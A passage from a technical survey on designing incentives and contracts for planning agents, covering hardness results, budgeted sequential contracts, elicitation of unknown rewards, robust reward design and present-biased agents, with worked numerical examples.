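With costs and rewards between 0 and 1, the designer loses at most $2\sqrt\delta-\delta$ compared with the best contract for an exact planner. This bound is 0.19 for $\delta=0.01$ and 0.02 for $\delta=0.0001$. In the proof, the designer again gives the agent a share of the designer's net earnings. In some instances with many actions, the loss comes arbitrarily close to the bound.

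Bacchiocchi and colleagues note that the same task is NP-hard to approximate in Stackelberg games, where the two players' payoffs from an action have no fixed sum. The algorithm also does not solve the problem for long processes, because treating each policy as an action would make $n$ exponentially large.

### When the agent's own problem is hard

In *An Algorithm-to-Contract Framework without Demand Queries*, Doron-Arad and colleagues consider an agent that selects from $n$ tasks within a time limit. Task $i$ costs the agent $c_i$ and earns the designer an expected reward of $p_i$. The designer pays the agent a share $\alpha$ of the total reward and keeps the rest.

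For a given $\alpha$, the agent faces a knapsack problem in which task $i$ is worth $\alpha p_i-c_i$. Even confirming that a proposed set of tasks is the agent's best choice can therefore be hard. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can return a share and a set of tasks that satisfy either of the following:

- The set is exactly optimal for the agent, and the designer gets at least some fixed fraction of the best value, even with a fixed additive error allowed on top.
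- The designer gets exactly the best value, and the agent gets at least some fixed fraction of what it could earn.

The designer has to relax both the budget and the value requirements, whereas for trees and deterministic processes relaxing either one is enough. If both parties accept $1-\varepsilon$ times their best payoff, Doron-Arad and colleagues find a suitable contract in time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

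Bollini and colleagues could restore exact obedience because they could recompute the agent's best response after changing the payments. Here, recomputing it would require solving a knapsack problem. If the agent cannot solve that problem exactly either, it may well accept slightly less than its best payoff, but the contract does not guarantee that it will choose the proposed tasks.

### A budget that must last for several agents

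Designing payments for hidden actions is even harder under a budget. The survey *Combinatorial Contract Design* reported that a budget can rule out any finite approximation ratio when agents' contributions to a shared project overlap. Better guarantees are possible when the agents work on separate tasks.

*Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing*, by Feldman and colleagues, assumes that each of $n$ agents completes its own task and that the values of the tasks add up. The designer knows every agent's costs and outcome probabilities. It approaches the agents one at a time and sees each outcome before making the next offer. Total payments must stay within the budget whatever the outcomes, and unspent money has no value.

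History matters here because it determines how much money is left. Suppose the budget is 1 and there are three agents:

| Agent | Cost of effort | Value of effort | Outcomes after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 2/3 | A with probability 1/3, B with probability 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | C or D, equally likely |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Always the same |

None of these outcomes can occur without effort. The designer offers agent 1 a payment of 1/2 for outcome A and nothing for B. After A, half the budget remains, and the designer offers agent 2 a payment of 1/2 for either outcome. After B, the whole budget remains, and the designer offers agent 2 a payment of 1 for D and nothing for C. If C then occurs, the designer can still afford to pay agent 3.

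This plan is worth 2 on average. A designer who fixes all three contracts in advance can get at most 5/3, even if they can still adapt the order in which they approach the agents.

How closely a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best adaptive plan depends on which numbers stay bounded as the problem grows:

| Bounded numbers | Guaranteed share of the best value |
|---|---|
| Agents and outcomes | All of it |
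| Agents and actions | $1-\varepsilon$, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$ |
| Outcomes only | 1/16 |
| Actions only | $1/(16(1+\varepsilon))$, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$ |
| Agents only | $1/n$ |
| None | No constant share, unless P equals NP |

The share of 1/16 comes from a linear program that gives each offer a deadline, which is the most the designer can have spent before making that offer. The algorithm selects each offer with one eighth of its probability in the program's solution. It then goes through the selected offers in deadline order and skips any whose deadline has passed. The constraints limit the expected spending before an offer to half its deadline, so the designer can make each selected offer with probability at least 1/2, and multiplying 1/8 by 1/2 gives 1/16.

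The share of $1/n$ is much simpler to achieve. The designer spends the whole budget on the one agent that yields the most value when given all of it. No agent contributes more to the best plan than it would with the full budget, so this agent alone yields at least $1/n$ of the best plan's value.

The proof that guaranteeing a larger share is NP-hard uses identical agents, each with one valuable action, worth 1 to the designer. To induce that action, a contract must pay for a set of outcomes that solves a covering problem, and any payment leaves too little money for the next agent. It is NP-hard to tell apart two cases of this problem. In the first, a small set of outcomes is enough, so the designer usually pays nothing and keeps its budget for the next agent. With five agents and a 2% chance of paying each time, the expected value is 4.8. In the second, nearly every outcome requires a payment,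 so the money usually runs out after the first agent and the value is close to 1.

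## When the agent's rewards or planning are not what the designer assumes

A bonus of 1.1 makes *safe* as good as *risky* only if *risky* is worth 2 to the agent. If it is worth 2.1, the agent still takes *risky*. Almost all the algorithms so far take the agent's rewards as given, and most also assume that the agent plans exactly. A designer who lacks this knowledge can prepare offers that work for several possible agents, or learn the rewards from the agent's responses. If the errors are small, some slack in the design may be enough.

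### One set of offers for several possible agents

In *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, Savas, Gupta and Topcu consider an agent that belongs to one of finitely many types. The designer knows each type's reward function but not which type it faces. The designer offers payments for actions and pays only for those the agent takes. The goal is to minimise the expected total payment to the most expensive type, while ensuring that every type reaches a set of target states with the highest possible probability. The agent looks only one step ahead, so in each state it takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and payment. Ties go against the designer, so every offer has to be slightly larger than the amount that would create a tie.

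If the designer knows the type, the problem is easy. Apart from the tiny amount that breaks the tie, the price of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\phi(s,a)=\max_{a'}R(s,a')-R(s,a).$$

Offers in other states don't affect this price, because the agent looks only one step ahead. The designer pays only for actions the agent takes, so the cost of a policy is the expected sum of their prices. There is no budget, so the designer doesn't face a knapsack problem. It only has to find the cheapest way to the target, which it can do in polynomial time with a linear program.

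When the designer doesn't know the agent's type, rewarding more than one action can lower the worst-case payment. Suppose two actions, *left* and *right*, both lead to the target. Type A loses 0.3 by going left and 0.6 by going right, and type B the reverse. If the designer pays only for *left*, it has to offer slightly more than 0.6 to steer both types. If it offers slightly more than 0.3 for each action, type A goes left and type B goes right, and the worst-case payment is about half as large. The agent's choice also reveals its type, so the designer can make better offers later.

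In a longer process, the designer has to plan what it will learn from each offer. Savas and colleagues prove that this adaptive problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and researchers consider P = PSPACE even less likely than P = NP.

The problem becomes NP-complete if offers may depend only on the current state, even when all transitions are deterministic. It is also NP-complete if the designer may reward only one action per state, even when each type has the same rewards in every state. The proof for one action per state uses the set cover problem, which asks whether some $M$ out of $K$ given sets together contain every element.

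The process has one type for each element and one action for each set, plus an action *wait*. Waiting has zero cost and moves the agent through $M$ states in a row, but if it waits in the last one, it can never reach the target. Every other action leads straight to the target. For a given type, a set's action has cost 1/2 if the set contains that type's element, and $K+1$ otherwise.

With one rewarded action in each of $M$ states, the designer can select at most $M$ sets. An offer of 1 is enough for every type whose element is in the selected set. If the sets are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {2,3,4}, and $M=2$, the designer offers 1 for the first set in the first state and 1 for the second set in the second state. Type 5 waits once, accepts the next offer and reaches the target. If the sets are instead {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {2,5,6}, any two of them leave out an element, and the type for that element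 demands at least 4.

The argument also works with any penalty larger than $K+1$. With a penalty of a million, the best worst-case payment would be at most 1 when a cover exists and at least a million otherwise. So no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed approximation ratio for this version unless P equals NP.

The difficulty disappears if one type needs at least as large an offer as every other type for each action in each state. The designer can then solve the linear program for that type alone. If the designer makes offers only for the wanted actions, every other type accepts them too. In the example with *left* and *right*, neither type needs the larger offer for both actions.

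Even without such a type, the designer can use the same program after setting each action's price to the highest that any type demands. This design works for every type but may pay more than necessary. Solving the problem separately for each type gives a lower bound on the cost, because knowing the type can never raise it.

Savas and colleagues tested their algorithms for state-based offers on two small problems. In the first, a retailer sells four products to a customer of one of three types, and a mixed integer program found the best discounts in 0.4 seconds. In the second, a ridesharing company uses offers to lead a driver, also of one of three types, across a map of Austin divided into 54 regions. The exact program ran out of memory after six hours on this problem. A local search took 26 minutes, and the lower bound showed that its design cost at most 1.52 times the optimum.

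### Learning the rewards from the agent's responses

A designer who interacts with the same agent repeatedly does not need a list of agent types. Zhang and Parkes propose active indirect elicitation, in which the designer offers incentives, observes the resulting policy and rules out all reward functions inconsistent with it.

Suppose the designer knows everything about the choice between *risky* and *safe* except the reward for *risky*, which could be anything from 0 to 4. Without incentives, the agent takes *risky*, so the reward for *risky* is at least 0.9. The designer offers a bonus of 1 on *safe*, and the agent still takes *risky*, which raises the lower limit to 1.9. When the designer offers 2, the agent switches to *safe*, so that reward is at most 2.9.

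In a larger process, each observed policy gives a set of linear inequalities, which require the policy's actions to have the highest Q-values under the unknown rewards plus the known incentives. The incentives reveal the scale of the agent's rewards because their own size is known. Observing the agent without incentives would not reveal this scale, since multiplying all its rewards by ten would not change its behaviour.

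For a designer with its own objective and a spending limit, the method works as follows:

1. Find a reward function that is consistent with all responses so far and under which affordable incentives would induce a policy worth at least $\kappa$ more to the designer than the best one observed. The policy must win by a margin of $\varepsilon$ in Q-value.
2. Offer these incentives and observe the agent's policy.
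3. Add the corresponding inequalities. If the policy is the best so far, store the incentives.
4. Stop when no such reward function remains, and return the stored incentives.

Zhang and Parkes prove that this process always ends. The final policy is worth at most $\kappa$ less to the designer than the best policy that incentives within the designer's budget could induce with margin $\varepsilon$.

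The proof uses the margin. Suppose the designer guesses a reward function $\hat R$ and the agent does not respond as predicted. If the agent's true rewards differed from $\hat R$ by less than

$$\delta=\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma}$$

in every state, the predicted policy would still have been optimal. The response therefore rules out a whole cube of reward functions around $\hat R$, and only finitely many such cubes fit into the space of possible rewards. If the agent does respond as predicted, the best observed value rises by at least $\kappa$, which can also happen only finitely often.

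This argument's bound on the number of rounds is too large to be useful. With 16 states, rewards between −4 and 4, a margin of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.7, there is room for about $10^{57}$ cubes. In tests on the child's walk home, with ten random instances per size and at most 16 states, the best way of choosing guesses needed fewer than 7 rounds on average. This method picked reward functions far from the boundary of the remaining region, and incentives with as large a margin as possible, so that each wrong guess would rule out many alternatives. Each round requires solving a variant of the integer program for known rewards.

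If the designer has already chosen a target policy, each round is easier to compute. In *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes describe a polynomial-time version whose number of rounds is, with high probability, logarithmic in the size of the search space. This version stops as soon as the agent follows the target policy, so the designer may offer a larger bonus than necessary. In the example, it would stop at a bonus of 2, although 1.1 creates a tie and any larger bonus is enough.

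Both versions assume that the agent's rewards stay the same and that it ignores the effect of its behaviour on future offers. An agent that expects further rounds could refuse a bonus of 2 in the hope of getting 3. The agent must also plan exactly, because a single mistaken response can rule out its true reward function. Zhang and Parkes expect mild violations of these assumptions to cause no major problems, but the convergence proof does not cover them.

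### Leaving room for small errors

Two designs that look equally good under the designer's model can differ greatly in how much error in that model they tolerate. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu and colleagues look for the design that tolerates the most error among those that are best under the model. In their main model, a defender divides a budget among decoys in a computer network and earns a reward of 1 if an attacker reaches a decoy instead of a real target.

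The allocations of money that make a given attacker policy optimal form a region with flat sides. On the region's boundary, the attacker is indifferent between policies, and an ordinary solver may return a boundary point. Wu and colleagues instead choose a point inside the region for a policy that is best for the defender. If the point has margin $c$, the policy remains optimal when the allocation changes by up to $c$ in total.

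Such a design has three guarantees:

- The defender gets the best value however the attacker breaks ties.
- It still gets this value if the attacker misjudges the added rewards, as long as the errors add up to less than $c$.
- If the attacker chooses with some randomness, the defender keeps at least the following share of the best value:

$$1-\frac{2\tau\ln|A|}{b\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature of the attacker's choices, and $b$ is how much total discounted reward the attacker loses by following the best suboptimal deterministic policy instead of an optimal one. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and $b=0.1$, the guaranteed share is 72% at $\tau=0.001$, but the formula gives no guarantee at $\tau=0.004$.

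In the knapsack example with a budget of 0.75, the extra 0.025 on each bonus also covers small errors in the costs. If the first action costs the agent 0.32 instead of 0.3, the agent still takes it. Without the extra, the designer would lose the first state, and the designer's value would fall from 0.33 to 0.17.

To find the most tolerant design, Wu and colleagues use mixed integer programming first to compute the best value and then to search for the largest margin among the allocations that achieve it. Checking a margin only requires raising and lowering the reward at each decoy separately, which takes two checks per decoy. The search usually took 10 to 20 steps. Each step took a laptop between 0.2 seconds and 6 minutes on a grid with 36 cells, and at most 85 seconds on one with 100 cells.

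The tests compared this design with one from an ordinary solver, first against an exact attacker that breaks ties in the worst way and then against one that chooses with a temperature of 0.1:

| Defender's value | 36-cell grid | 100-cell grid | Network attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best value with an exact attacker | 0.433 | 0.495 | 0.655 |
| Ordinary design, worst ties | 0.398 | 0.494 | 0.248 |
| Robust design, worst ties | 0.433 | 0.495 | 0.655 |
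| Robust design, temperature 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.583 |
| Best possible at temperature 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.194 | 0.620 |

In the network, the ordinary design loses more than half its value through ties alone. But the robust design fails on the 100-cell grid when the attacker's choices are noisy enough. A defender who knew the temperature could still have achieved 0.194 there.

If any design achieves the best value however the agent breaks ties, then some design does so with a positive margin of unspent budget, which a robust design requires. This result applies to a defender who values exactly the states where it can place rewards. For other objectives, slack in the allocation may not help. Suppose two routes lead the agent to the same bonus, and the designer values only one of them. The agent is indifferent between the routes however large the bonus is. Wu and colleagues extend their guarantees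 to designs that leave slack in the agent's whole reward function, but do not establish when such a design exists.

### Agents that overweight immediate costs

Some planning errors are systematic. *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Albers and Kraft, 2016) studies an agent that counts the cost of its next step in full but multiplies all later costs and rewards by a factor $\beta$ below 1. The agent replans after each step and may abandon a plan it preferred earlier. The model is a deterministic process without cycles, in which each step has a cost and the designer can place rewards in the states. The designer wants the agent to reach a goal, and the designer's cost is the total reward the agent collects.

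Albers and Kraft illustrate this with a family that wants Alice to wash the car. Washing it costs her 1. Afterwards she can stop at no cost, or clean her room at a cost of 6 and collect a reward. Her factor $\beta$ is 1/3.

Suppose the family promises 10 for the clean room. Before washing the car, Alice values the whole plan at $-1+\tfrac13(10-6)=\tfrac13$, so she starts. Once she has washed the car, cleaning the room costs her 6 immediately for a reward she values at only 3.33. She stops, and the family gets a clean car without paying her anything. A reward for the car wash alone would have had to be at least 3.

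The promise has to be at least 9 to get Alice started and less than 18 to keep her from cleaning the room. A larger process may need a series of such promises, and a reward that attracts the agent at one point can distract it at another. Albers and Kraft prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether the designer can get the agent to the goal within a given budget, even if the budget is zero. This holds for any $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1.

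The proof uses the set packing problem, which asks whether $k$ of the given sets are mutually disjoint. The process has $k$ levels, with one state per set on each level, and the agent climbs from level to level. Suppose the sets are {a,b}, {b,c} and {c,d}, with $k=2$ and $\beta=0.5$. The costs can then be as follows:

- Moving from the start to level 1, or from level 1 to level 2, costs 0.4. The last move from level 2 to the goal is free.
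- Each state also has a side exit to the goal. Entering it costs 1, and the designer can place a reward there.
- A level-2 state has a way back to the side exit of each level-1 state whose set overlaps with its own. The first step back is free and the next costs 1.2.

The designer places a reward of 1.8 in the side exit of {a,b} on level 1 and another in the side exit of {c,d} on level 2. At the start, the plan to collect the first reward has a perceived cost of $0.4+0.5(1-1.8)=0$, which is just acceptable, so the agent sets out. When it reaches {a,b}, the side exit has a perceived cost of $1-0.9=0.1$, so the agent does not take it. The plan to collect the level 2 reward now has a perceived cost of 0, and the agent moves up. At {c,d} it again refuses the side exit and takes the free step to the goal without collecting either reward.

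Suppose the designer had used {b,c} on level 2 instead. This set overlaps with {a,b}, so a path leads back to the first reward, with a perceived cost of $0.5(1.2-1.8)=-0.3$. The agent prefers this path to the free step to the goal. After one step along it, the agent faces an immediate cost of 1.2 for a reward that it values at 0.9, and gives up. The rewards therefore work only if the chosen sets are disjoint. The proof shows that every design with a zero budget must use a series of such uncollected rewards, one per level.

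Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum budget within any ratio unless P equals NP. If the minimum is zero, even an algorithm with a ratio of a million must return a design that requires zero budget, which would solve the set packing problem. This argument relies on the minimum being zero, so it does not rule out an additive guarantee.

The problem is easy at $\beta=1$, where the agent plans exactly and the designer only has to put a reward at the goal that equals the cost of the cheapest path. It is also easy at $\beta=0$, where later rewards have no effect.

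Removing options can help where extra rewards don't. In another example, washing the car takes $i/50$ units of effort on day $i$, the reward is 1 and $\beta$ is again 1/3. Every day, Alice would rather wash it tomorrow, and on day 50 she gives up. With a deadline on day 16, she washes the car that day, because the effort of 0.32 is below the 0.33 at which she values the reward. If the designer places a single reward at the goal and may remove options, Albers and Kraft can approximate the smallest sufficient reward within a factor of $1+\sqrt n$ in a process with $n$ states. Achieving a factor of $\sqrt n/4$ is NP-hard. For 100 states, these factors are 11 and 2.5.

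### Imperfect planning can also smooth the problem

Yu and Ho (2022), in *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, study a wider class of biased agents, described by general functions for discounting the future. They formulate the designer's task as a constrained optimisation problem and test their algorithms in simulations and with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Ben-Porat and colleagues note that bounded rationality can make the designer's problem continuous, which allows gradient methods.

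These methods are still guaranteed to reach only a stationary point. Suppose the agent in the three-state knapsack example chooses actions with a temperature of 0.1, and the budget is 0.7. Bonuses of 0.3 and 0.4 in states 1 and 2, the best design for an exact planner, now induce each costly action only half the time and earn the designer 0.17. No small shift of the budget between states improves on this, so a gradient method that starts from this design stays there, even though putting all 0.7 into state 3 would earn 0.28.

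Smoothing does not remove the worst-case hardness either. If the temperature is low enough and the designer has a little slack in the budget, the smoothed value is almost the same as the value with an exact planner, so finding the best design still amounts to solving a knapsack problem.

### Which guarantees survive an error in the model

A margin in score protects against errors in the rewards as well as errors in planning. A score is a weighted average of rewards, so if every reward is off by at most $\eta$, no score is off by more than $\eta$, and no comparison between two policies shifts by more than $2\eta$. If the agent also falls short of its own optimum by up to $\kappa$, it still follows one of the policies that the designer planned for whenever

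$$2\eta+\kappa<\varepsilon.$$

With a margin of 0.05, rewards that are off by up to 0.02 leave room for planning errors of just under 0.01.

Present bias can easily change Q-values by more than such a margin. In the earlier example, a designer can give *safe* a Q-value lead of 0.5 with either an immediate bonus of 1.6 or a bonus of 1.78 in the later state $u$. If the agent multiplies all later rewards by $\beta$, the immediate bonus works when $1.6+0.9\beta>2$, or $\beta$ above about 0.44. The later bonus needs $\beta$ above 0.8. The two designs work equally well for an exact planner, but a designer who suspects present bias should use the immediate bonus.

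Limits on spending differ in the same way. If the agent can collect each bonus only once, a designer who limits the sum of all bonuses offered will never pay more than that limit, whatever the agent does. A limit on expected payments holds only if the designer predicts the agent's behaviour correctly. For example, Alice's family expects to pay nothing, but if her $\beta$ is 0.7 instead of 1/3, she cleans her room and collects 10.

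Approximation guarantees compare a design with the best one for the assumed agent, so they have little bearing on an agent with different rewards. The minimal bonuses that STAR computes for trees are especially fragile, because each creates an exact tie. Larger bonuses are safe in a tree because the designer places them only in states that the agent reaches through wanted actions, so they make only those actions more attractive. In a process with $H$ steps and rewards that are off by at most $\eta$, the minimal bonus needed for an action is off by at most $2\eta H$. With ten steps and errors of up to 0.01, adding slightly more than 0.2 to each bonus keeps every wanted action optimal.
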